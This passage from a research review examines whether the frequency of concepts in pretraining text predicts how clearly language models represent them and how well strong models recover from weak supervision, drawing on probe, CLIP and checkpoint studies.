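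Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested co-occurrence counts on a more complicated task, medical diagnosis. They took 719 medical exam questions, each with five possible diagnoses, and had GPT-4o pick out five symptoms or other findings from each. Then they used infini-gram to count how often each finding appeared within 1,000 tokens of each diagnosis, allowing for differences in spacing and capitalisation. A simple formula that chose a diagnosis from these counts was right 46.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on the same corpus scored 44.1%.

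So even crude counts can contain much of the information that a task requires. But they poorly predicted which questions the model would get right. Both methods were correct on 24.8% of the questions, compared with about 20.6% expected by chance. Negation may also have distorted the counts. Jia and colleagues left out findings that the exam question ruled out, but a web page explaining that a disease does not cause double vision would still have counted as a link between the two.

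### Copies and the choice of corpus

Any counting rule has to specify how to treat duplicates. Elazar and colleagues found that duplicates made up about half the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in the Pile, an older open corpus whose creators deliberately repeated some sources. A model is trained on every copy, so a measure of exposure should include them. But a thousand copies of one fact-check probably teach a model less about truth than a thousand different fact-checks, so the count is worth recording both with and without duplicates.

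The counts should also come from the corpus the model was trained on. Nik Khah counted how often 747 sentences from six novels appear in the corpora of two model families, and the correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in one corpus and ten times in the other. The frequency of a broad concept probably varies much less between corpora, because it doesn't depend on how many copies of a particular book each one contains. Still, using another model's corpus adds an error of unknown size.

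Researchers can easily search the wrong text, even for an open model. Nik Khah's index omitted the text that the OLMo 2 models were trained on in a short final stage of pretraining. Infini-gram also offers indexes for two OLMo 2 models that cover the later stages, which add about 35 billion tokens to the original 4.6 trillion. The Allen Institute for AI trained its newer Olmo 3 models on a different mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, according to an announcement quoted by Simon Willison. Infini-gram's public list does not include that corpus.

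### Concepts without fixed wording

Any phrase search will miss most demonstrations of honesty or harmlessness. The alternative is to draw a random sample of text and use a language model, or a smaller classifier trained for the purpose, to classify each document by whether it contains the concept. Xu and colleagues used a language model in a similar way to sort documents that contained questions from well-known tests. In 11% to 30% of cases, depending on the corpus, the question appeared without its answer, so the document did not demonstrate the task.

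Suppose a concept occurs in 0.1% of documents and a researcher samples 100,000 of them. On average, the sample will contain 100 examples. The standard error of the estimated share is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.001 × 0.999/100,000) ≈ 0.0001

where *p* is the true share and *n* is the sample size. This is 0.01 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples would give an estimate between 0.08% and 0.12%. That is precise enough to distinguish the concept from one that is twice as common. For a concept in 0.001% of documents, however, the same sample would contain one example on average, and more than a third of the time it would contain none.

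This calculation assumes perfect labels. If the classifier instead finds every real example but wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 documents, it adds 999 false positives to the 100 real examples. The estimated prevalence is then 1.1%, eleven times the true figure.

False positives also hide differences between concepts. With the same 1% error rate, concepts that really occur in 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of documents would seem to occur in 1.01%, 1.10% and 1.99%. A hundredfold difference shrinks to a twofold one, which would make any relationship with recovery much harder to detect. If the classifier makes more mistakes on some concepts than on others, it could rank them in the wrong order.

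There is a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of real examples that the classifier flags. In the example, the formula gives (0.01099 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true prevalence. But the correction is accurate only if the researcher knows the false-positive rate very precisely. If the researcher assumes 1% and the real rate is 1.1%, the corrected estimate is 0.2%, twice the true figure. If the real rate is 0.9%, the estimate is about zero. To reduce the error in the estimated false-positive rate to the sampling error of 0.01 percentage points, the researcher would have to test the classifier on about a million documents known not to contain the concept.

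Checking the flagged documents by hand takes much less work. Reading all 1,099 would remove the false positives and leave the 100 real examples, but it would not reveal any that the classifier had missed. If it had missed 20, they would be scattered among about 99,000 unflagged documents, and reading 1,000 of those would most likely turn up none. A better way to check for missed examples is to gather a few hundred real examples from elsewhere and see how many the classifier flags. If it flags 80%, the researcher can divide the hand-checked count by 0.8, provided the gathered examples are about as hard to recognise as those in the corpus.

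Documents also vary greatly in length, so a simple random sample of them gives a one-line comment the same weight as an encyclopedia. Drawing equal-length passages from random positions in the corpus avoids this and is closer to how a model processes text.

### Two counting rules

For a capability task, take science questions in the format that Burns and colleagues used, where the model reads a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is correct. One question might ask which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. A counting rule could be:

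1. For each test question, have a language model identify the key term in the question and the correct answer, along with variants such as "CO2" for "carbon dioxide".
2. Count the training sequences that contain both, including duplicates. If the training sequences aren't available, use infini-gram with a window of 100 tokens.
3. Have a language model read 100 random matches, and multiply the count by the share that state the fact.
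4. Use the median across all questions as the task's prevalence, so that a few famous facts don't dominate.

The third step is necessary because many passages that mention both photosynthesis and carbon dioxide are about something else, such as climate change. If the terms appear together 40,000 times and 30 of the 100 sampled matches state the fact, the estimate is 12,000, with a standard error of about 1,800. This rule counts statements of facts instead of demonstrations because judging a science answer depends mainly on knowing the fact. A separate count of quiz questions with answers would measure how much practice the model had with the format.

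Suppose a safety task requires the model to judge whether a chatbot's reply would help someone hurt other people. There are no fixed terms to search for, so the rule must describe a kind of passage. A passage counts if it presents an action or advice and the author, or someone in the passage, makes clear whether that action or advice would harm others. Judgements that something is harmless also count, because the task requires both answers. Instructions for making a weapon don't count unless someone comments on the danger, and a crime report doesn't count if it gives no view of what the criminal did. Researchers should record these excluded passages separately, so they can test whether exposure to harmful text without any judgement attached predicts recovery.

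The researchers would draw 100,000 passages of 500 tokens each, in all the languages of the corpus, and set the classifier to flag anything that might qualify. Two people would then read the flagged passages independently. They will sometimes disagree, for instance about whether a sarcastic comment condemns dangerous advice or endorses it, so the researchers should decide how to count such cases before anyone sees the recovery scores.

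## Whether frequent concepts are represented more clearly

The evidence for the first premise, that prevalence produces salience, is good for simple facts and much thinner for concepts such as harm.

### Linear maps for facts

The most direct test comes from Merullo and colleagues, who studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. A language model holds a vector of activations for each token, and every layer of the model changes it. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model starts from its vector for "Miles Davis" and ends with a vector from which it predicts "trumpet". The steps in between are complicated and non-linear. For some relations, however, a single linear formula gives nearly the same result for every musician:

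object vector ≈ W × subject vector + b

Here the subject vector comes from a middle layer and the object vector from the last layer. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b. For each of eight examples of the relation, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in each part of the subject vector would change the object vector. W is the average of these sensitivities, and b is the average of what remains after subtracting W × subject vector from the object vector.

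They then checked whether the model relies on anything like this map. To make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar, for example, they inverted the map to find the change in the subject vector that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made that change inside the model, and checked its new prediction. The relation's "causality" score is the share of such edits that produce the intended prediction. It measures the effect of editing the activations, not whether frequency causes the map to form.

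Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, and two OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, they repeated the measurements at eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens of training. They excluded one relation, which continent a landmark is on, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

The causality score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occur together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own count and 0.59 for the object's. So it seems to matter that the text connects the two terms, not just that it mentions them. These figures are imprecise because there are only 24 relations. If we treat each relation as one data point, the 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from about 0.62 to 0.92.

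Scores averaged above 0.9, which the researchers considered nearly perfectly linear, once a relation's pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. These thresholds held at any stage of training, so a relation that passed the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens very likely had a good linear map by then. The thresholds are rough because a few famous pairs can dominate a relation's average.

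For some relations, the causality score doesn't match the model's accuracy. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time when given a few solved examples, but the causality score was 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average in the whole corpus. The model evidently stored these facts in a form that the linear map didn't capture, so a low score does not prove that a concept is missing. The score can also be higher than accuracy. At one point in training, the score for matching foods to countries was 65% while accuracy was 42%, though further training closed the gap.

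Merullo and colleagues also used the internal measurements to estimate how often an object term occurs. For relations they had held out, these estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, while estimates from the model's accuracy and confidence were much worse. Neither method was much better than guessing the average for estimating how often a pair occurs together.

### Frequency and performance

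Most other studies relate frequency to performance, which is a less direct sign of salience. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that language models did better at arithmetic when the numbers were common in the pretraining text. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention the relevant person or thing. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia models with their training data and many checkpoints, which let researchers follow such effects during training.

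Newer work on language models mostly confirms the trend. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. In 37 of the models, reference quality was higher on topics with more published papers, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Among the 16 models in the main analysis, model size explained 42% of the variation in quality and the number of papers another 18%. They could not see any model's training data, so the number of papers is only a stand-in for frequency. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that, among 81 genuine references, the model reproduced a work's details more accurately the more often other papers had cited it.

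*MemoReason* (2026) provides weak evidence against the premise. It replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model then answered questions about them. If familiarity with the names had helped, performance should have dropped most on documents with common names. The correlation between name frequency and the drop was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This evidence is weak because the paper averaged the counts of single names, which were also the poorer predictors for Merullo and colleagues. The result does suggest that a study with a careless counting rule could easily find no effect.

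The largest body of evidence concerns CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images to judge how well a text fits a picture. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five sets of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including image generators. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency.

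A common concept is also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could have produced this trend by itself. To check, the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test data from a set of 200 million. A model trained on the rest performed much worse overall, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. But the published trend lines average the results of many concepts with similar frequencies, which hides much of the variation between individual concepts. The relationship is likely to be looser in a weak-to-strong study with one data point per task.

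Frequency even predicts how well CLIP handles combinations it has never seen. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on images whose objects all occurred in the training data, but never all together. It summarised the objects' frequencies with the geometric mean, which is 1,000 for one object seen 100 times and another seen 10,000 times. CLIP's success at matching these images to their captions rose steadily with the logarithm of this mean, then levelled off in the best models as they approached perfect scores.

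That suggests CLIP learns each object separately, but context also affects how well it recognises them. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) compared how often two concepts share a caption with how often their separate frequencies would predict. CLIP was 14 percentage points less accurate at recognising an object in the most unusual 5% of pairings than in the most typical 5%. So a model may represent a common concept clearly in its usual setting and less clearly elsewhere. For example, a corpus with many judgements about harmful medical advice may not help much on a task about harmful code.

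### Abstract concepts

The concepts in these studies, such as capitals and brooms, are very different from honesty or harm. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations out of their main analysis, and the CLIP studies mostly concern things that can be photographed. A linear map from a country to its capital also differs from a linear probe that separates honest from dishonest answers.

In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues tested eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, and found a correlation of 0.42 between prevalence and salience. With only eight relations, the confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be as strong as for facts or could be zero. To guarantee that prevalence and recovery are positively related, the correlation between salience and recovery must exceed 0.57 if prevalence and salience have a correlation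 of 0.82, but 0.91 if theirs is 0.42.

Some direct evidence suggests that models can form linear representations of abstract concepts from ordinary text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict the text that follows.

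The researchers tested the idea by training small models on pairs of invented facts. In each pair, either both facts were correct or both were random. The models first memorised the facts, and only much later developed a linear separation between true and false. In theory, the benefit of tracking truth depends on the share ρ of pairs that are true:

benefit = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit per pair when half the pairs are true, 0.47 bits when 90% are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are true. So adding true statements to a corpus that is already mostly true would weaken the incentive to represent truth. The separation still emerged when 99% of the pairs were true, so even a weak incentive can be enough to produce it.

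The small models' training text contained no judgments of whether claims were true, so a count of fact-checks and marked exam answers would miss this source of learning completely. More exposure may still lead to clearer representations of abstract concepts, but the available counts may measure that exposure poorly. The evidence for toxicity is more encouraging. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes for toxicity were more accurate when the pretraining text included posts from an abusive forum.

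### Evidence that frequency is the cause

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot draw causal conclusions because retraining the models on altered corpora would have been too expensive. Common facts may also be simpler. Almost every text names the same capital for a country, whereas a rare relation may be ambiguous or poorly documented.

Their checkpoints show that common relations were already clearly represented early in training. If clear representations came only from a model's general ability, they should have been absent that early. Common relations may still be easier to learn for reasons other than their frequency, and researchers would have to choose the frequencies themselves to rule that out.

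Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested the effect of frequency with invented biographies. They gave each person a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, so no biography was inherently harder than another, and mixed the biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training text, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Raising frequency therefore improves recall, at least for invented facts. Gu and colleagues did not measure how the models represented those facts, so the result supports the premise only to the extent that recall and salience go together. They usually did in Merullo and colleagues' final models, where accuracy and causality differed by 11 percentage points or less on average.

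### Number of mentions and variety of wording

A count of mentions does not measure how varied their wording is. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had a single biography, the models could recite it, but after finetuning on questions about half the people, they still got almost every question about the other half wrong. Larger models, longer pretraining and different finetuning settings did not help.

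Accuracy improved greatly when the pretraining text included several versions of each biography, with different wording or sentence order. Using probes, Allen-Zhu and Li found that with varied text, the activations on a person's name contained facts such as the birthplace in a nearly linear form. With only one version, the model had spread the information over the other words of the biography, so it could not retrieve the facts from the name alone. This is a serious problem for predicting recovery from a simple count of mentions, because finetuning on correct answers failed to draw out facts memorised from a single version, and finetuning on weak labels would presumably fail as well.

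Two later studies also favour variety. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that models understood and recalled documents better when researchers replaced some repetitions with text that presented the same knowledge from other angles, keeping total tokens fixed. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained very small models and varied the number of contexts in which each fact appeared. More contexts slowed learning, so a moderate number worked best when training was short. But with too few, some models never learned to recall the facts in new contexts, however long they trained.

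However, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found that the variety of contexts in which a word appears had an extremely small effect on how models learned to predict it. The two findings are compatible because predicting a word in running text is close to recitation, which Allen-Zhu and Li's models could do without varied text. Answering a new kind of question is harder and closer to what a strong student must do.

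A better defence of counting is that the number of mentions and the variety of their wording usually rise together on the web. Thousands of people have written that Paris is the capital of France, in many different ways. Merullo and colleagues guessed that wording made little difference to their results because the correlation was so strong. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one, so a rare fact may benefit from varied text about similar facts. Counts are most likely to mislead when many of the mentions are copies, such as a legal notice on every page of a website. A count without duplicates is then probably the better predictor of salience.

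### The shape of the relationship

Later tests need to assume some relationship between count and salience. These invented scores, from 0 for no usable representation to 1 for a perfect one, show how much the options differ:

| Occurrences | Straight line | Logarithm | Sharp threshold | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
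| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The straight line is the least plausible because it implies that going from 1,000 to 2,000 occurrences helps no more than going from 99,000 to 100,000. Nearly all the evidence above conflicts with that.

A sharp frequency threshold describes the learning of individual facts well. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the training text fixed but used fewer people, so that each biography appeared more often. The model learned about 40% of all the facts in the full set when trained on 56% of the people, but almost none when trained on 62.5%. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever most improves prediction, so facts that are too rare aren't stored.

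The threshold in these experiments was a share of the text, not a number of occurrences. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Counts and shares rank concepts in the same order within a single corpus, but a study comparing models trained on different amounts of text should record both.

Larger models have lower thresholds. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the threshold was proportional to model size to the power −1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The difference between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B is in the same direction. These results support the assumption that some concepts are common enough for the strong student to have learned but too rare for the weak supervisor.

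*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) also reports a threshold, but it may reflect the method more than the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a long list of simpler features. A concept had to reach a certain frequency before the list included a feature for it, and longer lists included rarer concepts. The model could still have information about a concept that was missing from the list.

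Broad concepts should follow a smoother curve than single facts. Answering science questions, for example, depends on many facts, some far more common than others. Each fact may have a sharp frequency threshold, but the share of facts above their thresholds rises gradually as the whole subject becomes more common. Smith and colleagues used similar reasoning to justify an S-curve in the logarithm of frequency. In their fitted curve, a tenfold increase in the number of papers on a topic raises quality from 0.50 to 0.61, but only from 0.90 to 0.93 or from 0.05 to 0.08. The middle of the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, which would explain why studies that cover only part of the range report a logarithmic trend.

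An S-curve in the logarithm of the count is therefore the best working assumption:

salience = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ n − m)))

Here *n* is the count, *m* is the logarithm of the count at the midpoint, *k* sets the steepness, and *low* and *high* are the levels at the two ends. About 20 tasks are too few to estimate four unknowns well, so a small study should use log₁₀(1 + *n*) in its main analysis and fit the S-curve only as a check. It should also include concepts from the whole range of counts. If every concept occurred more than 10,000 times, the curve could be almost flat across the tasks, and finding no relationship would not count against the premise.

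## Whether clearly represented concepts recover better from weak labels

The second premise is that salience produces recovery. There is good evidence that students become more accurate when the strong model represents a concept more clearly, but much less that they close a larger share of the gap, because a clearer representation also raises the ceiling.

### Making a concept more salient

Burns and colleagues came closest to a direct test in 2023, when they tried to make a concept more salient before finetuning. Earlier research had found that a language model trained further on online reviews develops a clear representation of sentiment, even without being told which reviews are positive. Burns and colleagues applied this idea to the reward-modelling data behind ChatGPT. They left out people's preferences and trained the strong model to predict every reply, including those people had ranked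 worst. Then they finetuned it on weak labels as before.

The extra training raised recovery by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models finetuned on correct labels, so comparing the improved student with the old ceiling would have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers therefore gave the strong ceiling model the same extra training. Recovery still rose when the weak supervisor also received it.

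This fits the prevalence hypothesis, because the strong model had simply been trained on more relevant text without labels. But the researchers did not measure salience before and after this training, so the gain may have another cause. The model also adapted to the conversation format. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the model may have learned from them what a good reply looks like. It also trained on this text all together, right before finetuning, and the text came from the same dataset. Similar text scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens could have a much smaller effect.

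### Probes and prompts

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues measured salience with linear probes. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with correct labels on the strong model's final activations averaged 72% accuracy, while finetuning on correct labels averaged 82%. Most of these concepts were therefore only partly available to a linear classifier.

The researchers then finetuned the model on weak labels and trained a probe on it with correct labels. This probe averaged 78%, which closes 60% of the difference between 72% and 82%, and it was clearly more accurate than the strong student's own answers. Finetuning on partly wrong labels had made the right distinction easier to find inside the model, even where the student's answers did not follow it.

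Training on weak labels can increase a concept's salience, so a concept that is hard to find in the pretrained model may still recover well. Because this training changes the model, researchers who want to predict recovery have to probe it beforehand.

Raw probe accuracy is a poor way to compare the salience of different tasks, because a probe also scores badly when a task is hard. A better measure divides the probe's advantage over guessing by the ceiling's. Here the average ratio is (72 − 50)/(82 − 50) = 0.69. But the ceiling then appears in both salience and recovery, so if chance lowers the measured ceiling, both go up and will seem related even if they aren't. Researchers can avoid this by training two ceiling models, testing them on different questions, and using one for each measure.

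How well prompting works is another indication of salience. On many of the seven tasks Burns and colleagues tried, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as finetuning them. They suspected that prompting benefits more than finetuning when the pretraining text already contains similar tasks. If they are right, prompting scores should follow prevalence more closely than recovery does.

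### A clearer representation with lower recovery

The image experiment shows why student accuracy and recovery need separate treatment. AlexNet supervised two models pretrained without class labels. Each student was a linear probe on one of these models, which was kept frozen. The ceiling was the same kind of probe trained on correct labels, so in this experiment it also measures salience.

| Pretrained model | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Student minus weak | Recovery |
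|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.42 |

ViT-B/8 represented the image classes more clearly than ResNet-50 and produced the better student, but its recovery was lower. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers trained the ResNet-50 probes for 20 passes through the data and the ViT-B/8 probes for only 5. Still, in this comparison salience appears to help if judged by the students' accuracy but hurt if judged by recovery.

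The theory in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that the student falls short of the ceiling on whatever the strong model can represent but the weak supervisor could not learn, because weak labels lack information that correct labels contain. A strong model that represents far more than its supervisor therefore has a higher ceiling but can also fall further short of it. The student's shortfall was 3.0 points with ResNet-50 and 10.7 with ViT-B/8.

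This is a problem for the second premise as it stands, because extra salience that only correct labels can draw out lowers recovery.

### Salience during pretraining

The checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues provides the most evidence on the second premise. Their strong models were checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were smaller models from the same families. They used two datasets of paired chatbot replies, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each dataset, they used 4,000 examples with correct labels, another 4,000 for the weak labels and 4,000 for testing.

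Students built on the earliest checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors, while those built on later checkpoints did. For Pythia, the failures covered roughly the first 15 checkpoints. The fifteenth comes from step 4,000 of 143,000, when the model had completed less than 3% of its training. These failures show that the student needs some pretraining, but not that a fully trained model has more trouble with its rarer concepts.

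At each checkpoint, the researchers also trained a linear probe on the last layer with correct labels. They compared the student's accuracy with the probe's accuracy and with evaluation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss reflects general ability, so if probe accuracy predicts the student's accuracy better than loss does, that would suggest that the specific concept matters. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight line explains, and the size of the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the checkpoints.

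| Model and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues concluded that probes are a better predictor than loss. That is clearly true for Pythia, but for OLMo, loss does marginally better on helpfulness by R² and better on harmlessness by rank correlation.

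Even the Pythia result is weak evidence for the premise. The probe correlations use only the first 50 checkpoints, which cover about the first 27% of Pythia's training and about the first 5% of OLMo's saved checkpoints. Almost everything about a model improves in this period, so an unrelated skill such as spelling would probably predict the student's accuracy too. Neighbouring checkpoints are also very similar, so 50 of them contain much less information than 50 separate models, and the tiny p-values in the paper (one is about 10⁻²⁵) greatly overstate the certainty. A stricter test would check whether unusually large rises in probe accuracy between two checkpoints come with unusually large rises in student accuracy.

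The study also covers only two tasks, while the premise is about differences between tasks. Even if probe accuracy tracked student accuracy perfectly during training on both datasets, the dataset with the clearer representation could still have the lower recovery.

The correlations are also weaker evidence about recovery because they use accuracy instead. If the supervisor stays at 60% while the student rises from 62% to 68% and the ceiling from 64% to 76%, recovery is 0.5 both times, so a probe that predicts the student's accuracy well may not predict recovery.

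The paper describes the students in two incompatible ways. The main text reports the accuracy of a linear layer on top of a frozen model, but the appendix describes finetuning for one pass through 4,000 examples at a learning rate of 0.00001. If the model was frozen, the student was a linear probe trained on weak labels instead of correct ones. Two probes on the same activations would almost certainly improve together, so the correlation would be little evidence about finetuning.

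The appendix is probably right, though only the training code could confirm it. Its settings are typical for finetuning a whole model and would be odd for training a linear layer alone. Burns and colleagues trained their linear probes with a learning rate 100 times higher and for 200 passes over the data. Yao and colleagues also describe weak-to-strong training as a non-linear process when they discuss the correlations.

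### Signal strength and alignment

Yao and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model of pretraining. Each input is a list of *d* random numbers, which we can picture as a point in *d*-dimensional space. The points spread out equally in every direction except one, the dominant direction, where their variance is 1 + λ instead of 1. The target concept is another direction, and the correct label depends on how far along it a point lies. Three quantities determine whether weak labels work:

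- λ is the signal strength, or how much the dominant direction stands out in the pretraining data.
- ρ is the alignment between the dominant direction and the target. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.
- φ is the supervisor's bias, which limits how far its systematic errors can distort the training signal.

Pretraining consists of principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. The estimate is poor when there are few samples or the signal is weak. Finetuning on weak labels then starts from the estimated direction. If that direction is close enough to the target, the useful part of the training signal outweighs the supervisor's bias and the student moves towards the target. Otherwise, noise can keep the student from reaching it.

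"Close enough" means that the cosine of the angle between the starting direction and the target is at least τ. For a large number of dimensions, the starting cosine is

ρ × √((αλ² − 1)/(αλ² + 1))

where α is the number of pretraining samples divided by *d*. Apart from a small safety margin, the student therefore needs

ρ ≥ τ × √((αλ² + 1)/(αλ² − 1))

Take τ = 0.65, which allows a starting angle of about 49 degrees, and α = 10:

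| Signal strength λ | αλ² | Alignment required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.65 |

If λ is below about 0.496, even perfect alignment is not enough. The standard formula for principal component analysis has αλ² + λ where the paper has αλ² + 1. Using the standard formula would lower the first requirement from 0.99 to 0.92 but leave the others the same to two decimal places.

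To connect this to the prevalence hypothesis, we could treat prevalence as something like λ, since a common concept accounts for more of the variation in a corpus. This is an interpretation, not a result in the paper. If it holds, additional text about a concept would help a great deal at first and then hardly at all, because raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the required alignment by 0.27, while raising λ from 3 to 10 lowers the required alignment by less than 0.01.

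It also implies that more text cannot make up for poor alignment. Suppose a corpus contains so much polite and rude writing that the model represents politeness very clearly. If a task is about harmlessness and politeness has an alignment of only 0.4 with it, more polite text will not bring the student close enough, because a polite answer can still be harmful, for example by explaining how to make a poison. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, students with an alignment of 0.1 failed however strong the signal was. So a researcher who counts how often a related concept appears, instead of the one the labels require, could find high prevalence and low recovery.

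Once the student starts close enough, the limit on its final error depends on the supervisor's bias and the size of the training steps, not on where it started. The theory therefore predicts that more salience makes the difference between failure and success up to a threshold, then adds little. If a fully trained model is above the threshold on nearly every common test task, a study of those tasks would find almost no relationship between salience and recovery.

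The proof covers a much narrower range than this example. In the three cases Yao and colleagues worked out, it guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target. The figure of about 50 degrees comes from their simulations. The analysis also assumes a single dominant direction, whereas a language model represents many concepts at once.

### Searching within a subspace

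*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a strong model that starts with a small subspace containing the target direction, rather than a single estimate of that direction. The weak labels then help the model find the right direction within the subspace. For example, pretraining might narrow a space of 1,024 dimensions to the 128 related to harm.

The number of weakly labelled examples the student needs then grows roughly as *s* to the power 1.5, where *s* is the size of the subspace. Cutting *s* from 128 to 32 reduces the number of examples by a factor of eight. If we treat more salient concepts as having smaller subspaces, the student would get closer to a salient concept than to an obscure one with the same number of weak labels.

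This only partly supports the premise. In the main theorem, the student's error in locating the target cannot fall below the supervisor's. Awano and Suzuki say that the student surpasses its supervisor because it learns the target while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialised supervisor never had. That advantage doesn't count towards recovery, which compares scores only on the target task. The theorem explains how weak labels can teach a salient concept efficiently, but not why a student would get 72% of the questions right when its supervisor gets 60%.

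Awano and Suzuki also offer an explanation for why extra unlabelled text helps in reward modelling. In their setup, the strong model generates its own training inputs, and the extra text would concentrate those inputs on the relevant subspace. They warn that the extra text could also damage the model's representations of other tasks by pulling them towards the target. They tested their theory only on synthetic data.

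### Rival concepts

A linear probe can show that a concept is available in the strong model, but not that the student will learn it from weak labels. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues on a preference for poems about the sun, a probe trained on correct labels would probably have found the preference almost perfectly. Their label-free method failed because nothing about judging poems suggested that the sun mattered. The salience that matters for recovery is therefore partly relative, since the wanted concept competes with every other concept that fits the weak labels about as well.

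A model may learn a common misconception instead of the truth. For example, many people believe that humans use only 10% of their brains, and a large corpus is likely to contain this claim many times. Suppose a task is to judge 1,000 claims, and common belief is correct on 800 of them and wrong on the other 200. The weak supervisor gets 720 of the 800 right but only 50 of the 200, because it has learned many of the misconceptions, so its overall accuracy is 77%.

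The student could follow either of two concepts, "true" or "commonly believed". The weak labels match the truth on 770 claims. They fit common belief better, matching it on 870 claims, which are the 720 easy claims the supervisor got right and the 150 misconceptions it endorsed. A student that follows common belief perfectly scores 80%. With a supervisor accuracy of 77% and a ceiling of 100%, its recovery is (80 − 77)/(100 − 77) = 0.13. If the student had followed the truth, recovery would have been 1. The strong model may represent truth very clearly whichever concept the student follows.

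Which concept fits the labels better depends only on the 200 disputed claims. The truth fits better if the supervisor labels more than half of them correctly. If it labels exactly 100 correctly, the two concepts fit equally well, and the student's prior inclination determines which one it learns. The supervisor then scores 82% overall, so recovery is 1 if the student's answers match the truth and −0.11 if they match common belief.

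The pretraining text presumably shapes that inclination. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses methods like that of Wen and colleagues and proves that searching for coherent labels amounts to preferring labels with a short description. The pretrained model determines which descriptions are short. Such a search would favour a misconception that has a shorter description than the truth.

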